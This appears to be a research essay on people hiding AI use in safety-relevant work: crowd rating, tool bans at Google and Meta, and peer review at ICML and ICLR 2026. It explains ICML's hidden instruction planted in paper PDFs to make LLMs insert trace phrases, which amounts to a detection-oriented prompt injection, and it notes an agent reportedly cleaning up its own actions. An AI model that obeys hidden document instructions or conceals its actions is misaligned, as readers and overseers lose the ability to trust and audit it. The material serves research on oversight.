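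The gap between 14% and 68% is partly due to the samples. The 408 people who donated their chat histories all used ChatGPT every week. In a follow-up with 500 of the survey's participants, only 63% did. If those weekly users behaved like the donors, about 43% of everyone surveyed would have used AI on a study at some point, three times what the list experiment found. This estimate is rough, because donors may be unusual. Forgetting may also explain some of the difference. A worker who asked ChatGPT for help twice in three years could easily answer "no" in good faith, even when promised secrecy.

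The study also shows that the question of how common undisclosed AI use is can have two very different answers. For a safety review, the share of people who have ever used AI without disclosing it matters less than which evidence that use affected. Undisclosed use at a rate of 1% would be trivial if it affected only routine test questions, but not if it affected the critique that persuaded the officers to approve a release.

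### Outside workers who supply safety evidence

Developers that pay outside workers for safety evaluation may face this problem directly. These workers can rate whether a model's answers are harmful, compare two answers, or take part in uplift trials, all of which are meant to capture human judgement or performance. If a worker asks a chatbot, the developer records a model's answer as a person's.

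In an uplift trial, hidden use could make a model look safer than it is. Suppose 50% of participants with access to the model complete a task and 20% of those without it do. The uplift is 30 percentage points. If a quarter of the group without access secretly use a similar model, that group's success rate rises to 27.5% and the measured uplift falls to 22.5 points. If a share *s* of the comparison group does this, the trial measures only (1 − *s*) of the true uplift. Participants have fewer chances to use AI secretly in a supervised laboratory than on a website, so the risk is greatest in trials that people complete at home.

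In other kinds of study, the error can be in either direction. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which AI help on 10% of responses reduced an experimental effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, and another in which AI help on 4.4% of responses inflated an estimate by 2.3 percentage points.

Researchers can't count on crowd workers to disclose AI use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey in which 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers said they had seen LLM-generated responses. Only nine of the 44 said that workers had volunteered the information. Workers also have little financial reason to obey a ban. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions that had been reviewed for payment in studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI, and the researchers running those studies had approved all 60.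 Removing written answers wouldn't solve the problem, because about half of all assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and safety evaluators often collect ratings.

One response is to control when workers see AI output. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on teaching AI agents to respect privacy, required annotators to submit their own labels and a written explanation before they saw an AI-generated comparison. They could then revise their answers. This keeps the project's own AI from influencing the first judgement, but it can't stop an annotator from opening a chatbot in another window.

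Another approach is to allow AI use openly. The annotators who compared AI responses for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of models that score such responses, could consult search engines and leading LLMs under strict guidelines. The published description lists the permitted models, so users of the data know that the labels are not purely human. Open permission removes the reason to hide AI use, though the labels are still not independent of AI.

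Because AI use is concentrated in a few workers, a developer with thousands of raters could find most of it by checking each person's work over time. Whether a panel of 20 experts includes a heavy user depends largely on luck.

### The price of admitting it

Crowd workers may hide AI use to protect their pay. Some salaried employees hide it because they are breaking a rule, and they can excuse the violation to themselves with the justifications that neutralization theory describes. But experiments suggest that employees may stay silent even where AI is allowed, because colleagues think less of people who say they used it.

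Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. Reif told PsyPost, in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, that the idea came from employees who hesitated to use AI because of how it would look, and not because of problems with its output. A poster from the project, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), describes three of the studies:

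- Employees expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and less diligent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source.
- Evaluators did judge employees this way, compared both with employees who had other help and with those who had none.
- In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

The first of these results matters most for explaining concealment. A penalty that nobody expected would give nobody a reason to hide anything.

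Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied trust in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that people who admitted using AI were consistently trusted less. A summary by the vendor Datbot puts the drop in trust at 18% among investors who learned that AI had helped to create an advertisement, and 20% among clients of graphic designers. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The drop was smaller among evaluators who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. A rule requiring testers to record AI use would therefore not necessarily protect them from losing trust when they comply.

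Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. Let *d* be the loss of trust from admitting AI use, *e* the loss from being exposed, and *p* the chance of being found out. Employees who care only about their reputation do better on average by staying silent whenever *p* is smaller than *d*/*e*. If, for illustration, exposure lost them one and a half times as much trust as disclosure, they would do better by staying silent unless the chance of discovery were above two thirds. Few safety reviewers who paste a report into an approved chatbot are that likely to be discovered. Many people disclose anyway, presumably because they value honesty or see no shame in using AI.

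It is less clear how strong the penalty is among technical staff. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code. Those who believed another engineer had written it with AI rated that engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. But the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticised the use of AI far less for practical tasks, such as writing code, than for social ones. Both findings can be true if using AI for technical work still carries a penalty, but a smaller one than for social tasks.

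Workplace culture may matter more than the task. In March and April 2026, Atlassian asked 961 US knowledge workers to rate a hypothetical colleague based on the same email, either with or without a note that AI had helped. Those who saw the note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. When the colleague said that using AI had supported the team and client, 51% would recommend them, compared with 43% when the colleague said it had saved time. Both did worse than colleagues who didn't mention AI.

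However, participants who said their team celebrated AI use showed almost no tendency to see AI users as lazy, and they rated AI users as more efficient. Atlassian relied on participants' descriptions of their teams rather than assigning them to a culture, so people who already approve of AI may simply work in such teams. Atlassian also sells to companies that want their staff to adopt new tools.

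If the pattern is real, staff at AI developers should have less to fear than most employees from saying that AI wrote their code. Safety reviews may be different. Colleagues who admire AI-written software might still be unimpressed by a reviewer who let a model do the criticising, because they wanted that person's independent judgement. In that case, staff would be most embarrassed to disclose the uses that decision-makers most need to know about. This is a conjecture, since none of these experiments tested a safety review.

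### A survey that protects the people who answer

A developer could use a survey method called randomised response to estimate how many of its reviewers hide AI use without learning which ones do. In one version, each member of staff privately flips a coin, says "yes" regardless of the truth if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails. Nobody can treat a "yes" as a confession, because it could be the result of the coin flip.

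The share of hidden users can still be estimated from the group's answers. About half of the staff say "yes" because of the coin. If the true share of hidden users is *π*, the expected share of yes answers is ½ + ½*π*. If 64% say "yes", then *π* = 2 × 0.64 − 1 = 0.28, so an estimated 28% have used AI without disclosing it. A manager who sees one person's "yes" can estimate the chance that this person is a hidden user as 0.28/0.64, or about 44%, which is higher than 28% but well short of proof.

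The coin adds noise, so the estimate is less precise. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically stray by chance, is 2 × √(0.64 × 0.36/*n*) for *n* respondents.

| Staff who answer | Standard error | Approximate 95% range around 28% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 points | 0% to 75% |
| 100 | 10 points | 9% to 47% |
| 370 | 5 points | 18% to 38% |

The developer would learn little from surveying 100 staff beyond that hidden use probably exists. Anthropic surveyed only 16 employees about the abilities of Opus 4.6, and with a sample that size, anywhere from none to three quarters of the team could be hiding their AI use.

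Surveying every member of a small team barely improves the estimate. It removes the uncertainty about people who were left out, but in a team of 16 the coin flips alone would still produce a standard error of about 21 percentage points. A direct question would give the team's true share exactly if everyone answered honestly, but the developer can't assume that they would.

The list experiment is also imprecise with small samples. Sehgal and colleagues got a range of 9.7% to 18.7% from nearly 2,000 respondents. With 100 respondents, the standard error would be around 10 points, as with the coin method.

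Some staff may also distrust the procedure. A reviewer who gets heads but has never hidden anything might dislike saying "yes" and answer "no" instead, which lowers the estimate. The method therefore suits a whole company, or several developers that pool their answers, better than a single safety team.

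## Restricted AI tools at Google and Meta

Research on shadow IT sorts its causes into enablers, motivators and missing barriers. In 2026, journalists reported conditions at Google and Meta that fit several of these causes. For much of the year, Google kept most of its staff from using rival AI coding tools that some of them preferred to its own. Meta limited what its engineers could do with the same tools while urging them to write more code with AI. The journalists relied largely on unnamed employees and internal documents. Their reports concern coding and general work, and none shows that anyone hid AI use in a safety review.

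### A preferred tool that most staff couldn't use

Claude Code and Codex are coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI. Google has its own coding tools, which run on its Gemini models. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that Google barred most employees from using the two rival tools because of security concerns (published in The Star as *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding*). But some of its engineers preferred Claude Code. Business Insider's *A new fault line has emerged inside Google* also reported that most staff could use only the company's internal Gemini tools.

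In the shadow IT literature, one of the two most common motivators is an official system that doesn't do what the work requires. A preference for Claude Code is a weaker motivator, because an engineer can prefer one tool and still manage with another. A shortage of computing power may have been the bigger problem. A former employee told Bloomberg that engineers often couldn't get enough of it to run the internal tools because so many teams were competing for it. That gives an engineer on a deadline a practical reason to use a different tool.

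Neither outlet reported that anyone used Claude Code in secret, which would have been inconvenient. A coding agent is most useful when it can read the code, so an engineer would have had to install it on a work machine or copy Google's code to another one. A safety reviewer who wants an LLM to criticise a draft only has to paste in some text. A ban on coding agents may therefore work better than a similar ban on chatbots in a safety review.

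Google disputed the suggestion that its engineers were falling behind. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had seen "tremendous adoption" of internal tools such as Antigravity, its coding platform. Earlier that month, a programmer had publicly called Google's engineering mediocre, and Willison (2026) quoted the responses in a blog post. In one, someone writing on Google's behalf said that over 40,000 of the company's software engineers used coding agents each week, and that staff had their own versions of Antigravity and other tools, as well as custom models. These answers are compatible with the reported ban, because engineers can use Google's tools every week without having permission to use Claude.

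### Uneven exceptions

Google's ban had exceptions, which employees could request if they had a business case, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. Three former employees said some teams at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, used Claude Code, including teams working on Gemini. They did not mention the teams that test Gemini for dangerous abilities, so it is unclear whether safety reviewers had access.

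The difference in access caused resentment. According to *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding* (2026), a summary of the dispute in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, one proposed solution was to take Claude away from everyone. DeepMind objected, and several of its engineers reportedly threatened to leave.

Exceptions can reduce shadow IT because they let employees get the tool they want legitimately. But they can also make breaking the rule easier to justify. Engineers who hear that Claude Code is a security risk, and then learn that colleagues are using it to build the company's most important model, may conclude that the risk is small. In neutralization theory, this justification is called denial of injury.

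In September Google largely ended the division. It gave engineers across the company access to Claude Opus 5 through Antigravity, according to a Business Insider report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *谷歌调整内部政策，允许全体工程师使用Anthropic Claude* (2026). Previously, only DeepMind and some employees on high-priority projects had permission, and some staff were frustrated with Gemini's limitations. A Google spokesperson confirmed that engineers could use selected outside models for specialised work, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default*. Amazon had made a similar change by May, when Orosz (2026) noted in *The Pulse* that it "finally" allowed Claude Code and Codex.

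Google's solution resembles the outcome for some shadow systems in the German and Swiss study, where the organisation kept a useful tool and took control of it. Engineers now reach Claude through Google's own platform, so the company is well placed to log their use. But each user has a quota, and an engineer who runs out halfway through a task has to switch to Gemini, wait, or go outside the approved system, which leaves a small incentive for shadow use.

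### Pressure to use AI

Google restricted which AI tools its staff could use while pressing them to use AI. One former employee told Bloomberg that AI use counted in performance reviews.

In the first half of 2026, the Meta division behind Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger wanted 65% of its engineers to write more than three quarters of their committed code with AI, according to Telecomlive's *Amid layoffs, Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta is asking engineers to use AI for…*, which relays another Business Insider report. Meta was laying off hundreds of people at the time, which probably made the target harder to ignore.

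By June Meta was also trying to control the cost. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026) reports that it was building a platform to track employees' AI use and spending in real time, and that it planned to set budgets and limit employees' use of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* (Mann) reports that a vice president also asked engineers across the company to make at least one code change a week with MetaCode, Meta's own coding agent.

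An engineer with a high target and a limited budget might pay for a private subscription, which Meta's platform would presumably not record. But pressure to use AI doesn't necessarily lead people to hide it. If managers reward AI use, staff have a reason to tell them about it, and perhaps to exaggerate it. They have no such reason to mention it in a test report, where readers may trust the results less if they know a model helped. A developer could therefore have excellent figures on how much AI its staff use but very incomplete records of where that use affected safety evidence.

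### A threat of dismissal

In February 2026, Wired reported that companies were restricting OpenClaw, an experimental agent that can control a user's computer. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* reproduces much of the report. A Meta executive, who spoke anonymously, had told their team to keep the agent off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. The executive considered the agent unpredictable and feared a privacy breach, but did not describe the warning as a rule for all of Meta.

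*Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, lists Naver, Kakao and Danggeun among the South Korean firms that banned the agent. Jason Grad, who runs an internet proxy company called Massive, warned its 20 employees about OpenClaw in January, before any of them had installed it.

The threat of dismissal probably deters some people from shadow IT, though surveys give mixed evidence on how well sanctions work. But it also makes it riskier for anyone who has already broken the rule to admit it. IT departments find some shadow systems because an employee asks for help, and an employee who expects to lose their job for using OpenClaw is unlikely to report that it has deleted the wrong files.

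The software company Valere, by contrast, let staff test the same agent after initially banning it. When an employee posted about OpenClaw in an internal channel for new technology, the company's president replied that its use was strictly forbidden. A week later, chief executive Guy Pistone let the research team run it on an old computer to look for security flaws. The team recommended restricting who could give the agent orders and protecting its control panel with a password. Pistone then gave a team 60 days to find out whether the company could make it safe.

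Valere's employees could thus pursue their interest in the tool openly, although the Slashdot extract doesn't show whether anyone there, or at Meta, also used it secretly. Pistone also worried that OpenClaw was "pretty good at cleaning up some of its actions". If so, an employer might struggle to work out afterwards what an unapproved agent had done.

### Rival output in training data

Google reportedly imposed its ban for security reasons. Meta later limited the use of Claude Code and Codex to keep too much of its rivals' output from ending up in its own models. In late June, The Information described internal guidelines for Meta's applied AI engineering division, which was building in-house replacements for the two tools. Meta feared distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. If an engineer had Claude write programming exercises and Meta then trained MetaCode on them,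 MetaCode could pick up some of Claude's abilities even though nobody had set out to copy Claude.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit using their models' output to build competing systems, according to The Decoder's *Meta restricts use of Claude Code and Codex*. In one memo, Meta told teams to pause some tasks because a leak into its training data could cause "serious escalations with partner companies". Anthropic had already cut off one competitor, OpenAI, from its models in 2025.

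Meta restricted the tools without banning them altogether. *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (The Next Web, 2026) describes Meta as still needing the tools and asking its staff to use them more cautiously. According to The Decoder, the rules barred engineers from using AI output to create test tasks or analyze code, and still required human review. Meta said it had clear rules for the responsible use of AI tools.

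These rules ban using a tool for a particular purpose but allow the tool itself, so a software inventory or spending report would not reveal a breach. It is unclear from the reports about Google and Meta whether the rules covered safety tests. But safety testers also write test tasks, and a similar rule for them would be equally hard to enforce.

The dispute over training data also gives staff an unusual reason not to disclose their use of AI. Employees who hide an ordinary app may be protecting themselves from their own IT department, but an engineer who records that Claude produced a set of test tasks may be creating evidence that a supplier could use against Meta. A manager might prefer not to have that record. However, Meta also has a commercial reason to demand accurate records, which a company that worries only about unapproved apps lacks, because Meta can't keep rival output out of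 its training data unless it knows which model produced which material.

### Strong tools of their own

Employees often use shadow IT to fill gaps in official systems, and those gaps are smaller at companies like Google and Meta than at most employers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in February 2026 that AI wrote roughly half of its new code. Since September, Google engineers have been allowed to use a limited amount of Claude as well as Gemini. Meta's engineers have an in-house agent and restricted access to two of the best outside agents. Staff with tools this good have much less reason to paste a safety report into a personal chatbot account.

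Some staff will still use unapproved tools, because they have run out of quota or don't want their employer to see what they asked. But undisclosed use at Google and Meta is more likely to involve approved tools that staff don't mention in the record. Coding may encourage this omission. When AI writes half of the new code, an engineer who doesn't label an AI-written function misleads few people, because colleagues already assume that AI may have written it. Readers of a safety review are less likely to assume that a model graded the answers or thought of the objections.

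Google's policy change in September makes this testable, although only Google has the data. If staff used outside AI services mainly because they couldn't get Claude at work, connections from work laptops to those services should have fallen after the change. AI use that goes unrecorded in test reports should not have fallen, and it may have risen, because engineers now had another good model available.

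## Undeclared AI use by peer reviewers at ICML and ICLR 2026

Two machine learning conferences provide many cases of reviewers hiding AI use while judging other people's technical work. The reports about Google and Meta contain no such cases, though they describe conditions that might lead staff to hide AI use. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the organisers caught 506 reviewers using LLMs after they had agreed not to. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it, and a company that sells detection software estimated that AI had written a fifth of the reviews.

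These reviewers are the closest published comparison to the people who check a safety case. They were machine learning experts working to a deadline under a written rule, and they had to decide whether the evidence supported someone else's claims. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed 1,486 of ICML's reviewers and area chairs afterwards. Of those who gave their position, 15% were industry researchers. Area chairs read a paper's reviews and recommend a decision, so their role is a little like that of the officers who read a critique before approving a release.

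The reviewers were also busy. ICML received 24,661 papers, nearly four times as many as in 2023. For every paper, authors had to nominate one of themselves to review for the conference as a "reciprocal reviewer". In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues offered free registration to the best quarter of reviewers and warned that reviewers who failed in their duties might have all their own papers rejected.

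### ICML's two policies

ICML had banned LLMs from reviewing in 2025. Before the 2026 conference, its programme chairs asked past reviewers what they wanted. About 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred permission, according to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*. Only 74 of the 500 people they contacted for this survey replied, but the chairs concluded that any single rule would alienate many people. They therefore ran two, which ICML published in full:

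- **Policy A** banned LLMs at every stage of reviewing, except where a search engine or grammar checker happened to contain one.
- **Policy B** let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text. They could not ask it to summarise the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, outline the review or suggest questions for the authors.

In ICML's example workflow for Policy B, reviewers could use an LLM to help them read the paper. They then had to form their judgement and write down their summary, criticisms and verdict without the LLM, before returning to it to improve the wording.

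Submitting authors required Policy A for 29% of the main-track papers. Half of the reviewers would accept either policy, 34% preferred B and 16% preferred A. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A, so most people under the ban had chosen or accepted it. But their choice was not entirely free, because anyone who wanted Policy A for their own paper had to be willing to review under it.

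These reviewers had clear notice of the rule. The review site displayed each reviewer's policy and repeated it on every paper. The review form also required them to affirm that they had followed it and that they understood a violation could get their own submissions rejected. In one of the shadow IT studies, by contrast, most rule-breakers did not know they were breaking a rule.

### How the hidden marker worked

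ICML looked for violations with a hidden marker, an instruction in a document that human readers do not see and that makes an LLM leave a recognisable phrase in its output. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explained the procedure in March 2026:

1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two of the phrases at random.
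3. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF to include both phrases in any review.
4. If a reviewer gave the PDF to an LLM and pasted its answer into the form, the phrases usually came with it.
5. The organisers searched each review for the two phrases belonging to that paper.
6. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer had spotted the instruction and was merely mentioning it.

The random draw protected innocent reviewers who happened to use some of the phrases in the dictionary, because it did not depend on what they would write. If a review contains *m* of the 170,000 phrases, the chance that both drawn phrases are among them is *m*(*m* − 1)/(170,000 × 169,999). For a review with two of the phrases, that is about 1 in 14 billion. Even if each of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban had contained eight, the chance of one or more false matches would have been only about 0.0001.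 Agarwal and colleagues calculated the same figure for the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A.

A detector that judges writing style can't offer this guarantee. *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which presents the method that ICML adapted, points out that such a detector would repeatedly accuse anyone who naturally writes like an LLM.

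They also had to solve a problem with testing thousands of reviews at once. Suppose there are 10,000 reviews and 1,200 possible marker phrases, and the organisers accept a 5% chance of making at least one false accusation. The usual correction divides that 5% equally among the reviews. The test could then flag a review only if it contained at most 0.05 × 1,200/10,000 = 0.006 candidate phrases, which is less than one, so it would never flag anyone.

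Rao and colleagues instead count every appearance of any candidate phrase in any review. The guarantee holds if the total is at most 0.05 × 1,200 = 60. If it is higher, they set aside the reviews or phrases with the most matches before checking which phrase belongs to which paper.

The marker is much worse at catching everyone who used an LLM. In ICML's tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. A reviewer could also find and remove the instruction, or rewrite the LLM's answer. The method was publicly known for almost the whole review period, and the organisers acknowledged that it might catch only the most careless users.

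Older models followed hidden instructions more reliably. In Rao and colleagues' experiments with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most reliable version of the marker, a made-up citation, appeared in 98.6% of the generated reviews. Over 94% of marked reviews kept the marker after another LLM paraphrased them. ICML used different phrases, so the two success rates are not strictly comparable. But sensitivity should fall further as models get better at ignoring hidden instructions, which developers want because attackers also use such instructions. By July, some respondents in Kim and colleagues' survey were calling ICML's marker "already obsolete".

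### What happened to the reviewers

The organisers detected LLM use in 795 reviews by 506 people under Policy A and deleted those reviews. Of the 506 people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers for a total of 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, and the organisers rejected those papers. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

Of these reviewers, 51 had the marker in more than half of their reviews. ICML removed them from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews. The remaining 455 may have used an LLM only when they ran short of time, or may have used one for all their reviews and edited the phrases out of some.

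ICML's response differs from what shadow IT research would predict. In the German and Swiss study of 27 shadow systems, organisations tended to keep systems that worked well. ICML deleted the flagged reviews regardless of their quality, and Agarwal and colleagues stressed that they were not judging the reviews' quality or the reviewers' intentions. A developer that reserves a critique for a human reviewer might likewise discard one written by AI, even if it was good.

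### How many reviews the marker missed

The 795 reviews were about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 that Kim and colleagues report were written under Policy A's ban. The organisers' figure of about 1% is less useful because its total includes reviews under Policy B, which let reviewers use LLMs for some tasks. The 506 reviewers were about 4.5% of the roughly 11,300 people who reviewed under Policy A.

One can also estimate the total number of cases from the number detected. Let *N* be the number of reviews for which someone gave the marked PDF to an LLM, *c* the share of cases in which the model follows the instruction, and *u* the share of users who paste the output unchanged. The expected number of detections is *N* × *c* × *u*, so with 795 detections and *c* at 80%, the estimate is *N* = 795/(0.8 × *u*).

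| Users who paste the output unchanged | Sensitivity | Estimated cases | Share of reviews under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 990 | 1.9% |
| Half | 40% | 1,990 | 3.8% |
| A quarter | 20% | 3,975 | 7.5% |
| A tenth | 8% | 9,940 | 19% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Even the last row leaves out reviewers who never uploaded the paper, such as someone who wrote their own review and asked a chatbot to polish it. Policy A also prohibited this, but the chatbot would never have received the marker.

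Under Policy B, the same test flagged about 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews. ICML didn't punish anyone for this, since the policy allowed reviewers to upload a paper and have an LLM polish the review. This was about twice the rate under the ban, but most people under Policy B had asked for permission to use LLMs, so the ban may not explain the whole difference.

### What reviewers and area chairs admitted

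In July, more than two months after the decisions, Kim and colleagues anonymously surveyed reviewers about their LLM use. Of the 732 who said they had been under Policy A, 22.5% admitted using an LLM. The survey excluded reviewers ICML had already caught. If the same share of the remaining Policy A reviewers used an LLM, about 2,400 escaped detection, and the marker caught roughly one in six of those who broke the policy.

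That is a rough extrapolation from a small and probably unrepresentative group. Reviewers with the conference's top rating made up 41% of respondents but only 25% of all reviewers. Adjusting for this changed the result only slightly, to 23.3%, but the adjustment can't correct for people who ignored the survey because they had something to hide.

A third measure gives a much higher number. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through a classifier made by Pangram, a company that sells AI detection software.

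| Method | What it counts | Result under ICML's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marker | Reviews that contain both phrases | 1.5% of reviews |
| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who admit any LLM use | 22.5% of reviewers |
| Pangram's classifier | Reviews it labels as AI-generated or mixed | 48% of reviews |

The classifier makes mistakes and may flag text from a grammar checker that Policy A allowed, so the 48% is not a rate of violations. Still, the three results fit the prediction that no single method finds most undisclosed use and that a confidential survey reveals much that technical checks miss.

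Policy B allowed reviewers to use LLMs for some tasks, but 36.5% of the 425 respondents under it admitted at least one use that it prohibited. About a quarter had asked an LLM to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% to identify strengths or weaknesses. The policy did not mention checking technical correctness, which 41% had used an LLM to do. The prohibited use is some evidence against the prediction that a good approved alternative reduces undisclosed use more than penalties do.

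Reviewers who acknowledged inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload or said they weren't sure where the boundary was. One reported sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". In a safety review, that would be much more serious than using an LLM to polish a paragraph.

LLM use was about as common among the area chairs. Of the 160 who responded, 47% had used an LLM in that role, most often to polish their writing or combine several reviewers' views. ICML had told area chairs not to use generative AI in any form. But Kim and colleagues, who include all four of ICML's programme chairs, write that area chairs received no specific guidance on LLMs. If even the people in charge overlooked the rule, many area chairs probably did too. A developer could make the same mistake by writing detailed AI rules for testers but leaving the rule for officers in a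 handbook that officers don't read.

### What the ban changed

ICML also ran an experiment that allows a fairer comparison of the two policies. It randomly assigned reviewers who would accept either policy, 1,008 to Policy A and 912 to Policy B. Kim and colleagues then compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers.

Pangram's classifier labelled 48.2% of a sample of reviews from the Policy A group as human-written, against 35.4% from the Policy B group. The share with signs of AI was about a fifth lower under the ban. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked crowd workers not to use LLMs, estimated use fell by only about an eighth. A strict rule with a severe penalty may work a little better than a request, but most of the apparent AI use remained.

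The policies made almost no difference to review scores or acceptance rates. The two groups' average scores differed by 0.002 points on a scale from 1 to 6, and their confidence was nearly identical. Reviews under Policy B were about 200 characters longer. ICML also randomly moved a tenth of the papers that allowed Policy B to Policy A. It accepted 27.0% of the papers it moved and 26.5% of the rest.

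The experiment can't show that undisclosed AI use does no harm, because it compared two rules, and many reviewers in both groups used AI. The rule changed the classifier's result for about 13 reviews in 100, so any effect of AI use on scores would appear about one-eighth as large in the comparison. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores ran from −0.067 to 0.071. Dividing both limits by 0.128, the change in apparent AI use, gives the range for a review whose author's AI use depended on the rule. That range is about half a point in either direction, on an ICML scale where one point separates "weak reject" from "weak accept".

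This calculation is rough because it assumes that the classifier is accurate and that the rule affected scores only through AI use. But it shows how much a near-zero average can hide. AI may also have made some reviewers too harsh and others too lenient. Those errors would cancel out across hundreds of papers, but not in a safety review that ends in one decision about one model.

### Disclosure at ICLR

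ICLR let its 2026 reviewers use LLMs but held them responsible for errors in the output. Reviewers and area chairs had to disclose any use, and Kim and colleagues note that even cosmetic help counted. Under a rule like this, using AI is a violation only if it goes undisclosed.

ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can examine them. Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, grew suspicious of wordy reviews that asked for unusual statistical analyses, and offered a reward to anyone who could scan the conference for AI-generated text. Pangram's chief executive responded the next day, and the company screened all 75,800 reviews. It classified 21% of them, or about 15,900, as fully AI-generated and found some sign of AI use in more than half, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, which relays a report in *Nature*.

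Pangram's classifier used only the wording of the reviews, whereas ICML's method relied on a marker added to the papers. The classifier sorted reviews into five levels, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. To measure false positives, Pangram ran it on peer reviews from 2022, before chatbots were widely available. It wrongly labelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI, about 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated. At those rates, 75,800 human-written reviews would produce about 76 false "lightly edited" labels, so errors of this kind could not account for the 21%.

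The test on old reviews didn't cover reviews that a person wrote and an LLM polished. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, which found that detectors frequently mistook such reviews for LLM-written ones. Some of ICLR's "fully AI-generated" reviews may therefore have started as a person's own criticisms. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a researcher's summary of the affair, notes that the classifier also seems to have missed some clearly AI-generated reviews.

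The 21% also does not measure how many reviewers broke the rule. Reviewers could meet the disclosure requirement by disclosing that an LLM had written the whole review, and could violate it by having an LLM polish a single sentence without saying so. Counting violations would require comparing each disclosure with what the reviewer did.

Some of the reviews were bad. One complained of "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because the LLM had failed to read its figures. In another case, researchers withdrew a promising paper after two very negative reviews, both labelled as entirely AI-generated by Pangram's classifier.

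ICLR responded by using detection software to select reviews for closer inspection. It said that area chairs would look for poor reviews, and it asked authors to send the chairs evidence such as invented references or false claims. Reviewers who submitted poor reviews could have their own papers rejected. This avoids punishing people solely because a classifier flagged their reviews, but a reviewer who secretly uses an LLM and carefully checks its answer will probably not be caught. That may be acceptable for a conference, because the authors still get an accurate review. Officers who rely on a safety critique also need to know whether a person reached the conclusion independently, especially since reviews written by similar models may miss the same problems.

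Outsiders could not run even a simple check of this kind on an AI developer, because developers usually publish at most a summary of their internal critique.

### AI help that reviewers needn't hide

Human reviewers miss a lot, which is a good reason to give them AI help openly. In one conference experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw deliberately inserted into a paper, while GPT-4 could find some such flaws. Among the ICML reviewers who used LLMs, 76% thought this improved their reviews, and the same share said it saved them time. But people are poor judges of their own work, so experiments are more useful than these impressions.

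*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a large experiment that ICLR ran in 2025, in which an AI agent commented on more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a complete review, the agent posted suggestions that only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see. Reviewers knew that an LLM had written the suggestions and were free to ignore them, and the agent could not change the review itself.

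Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who did not know which reviews had received feedback found them more informative. This is better evidence than a rating of length or polish alone, although a more informative review may not be more accurate. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had used the tool. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of that study, the reviewers valued the gain in efficiency but worried about fairness and accountability.

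NeurIPS, another major machine learning conference, designed its 2026 experiment to record what reviewers ask an LLM. It randomly assigns participating reviewers one of three conditions for each paper: no AI help, an LLM with minimal guidance, or an LLM with more structured guidance. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition applied. NeurIPS logs every prompt and answer along with the final review, but replaces identities with random codes. Both reviewers and paper authors must consent to take part.

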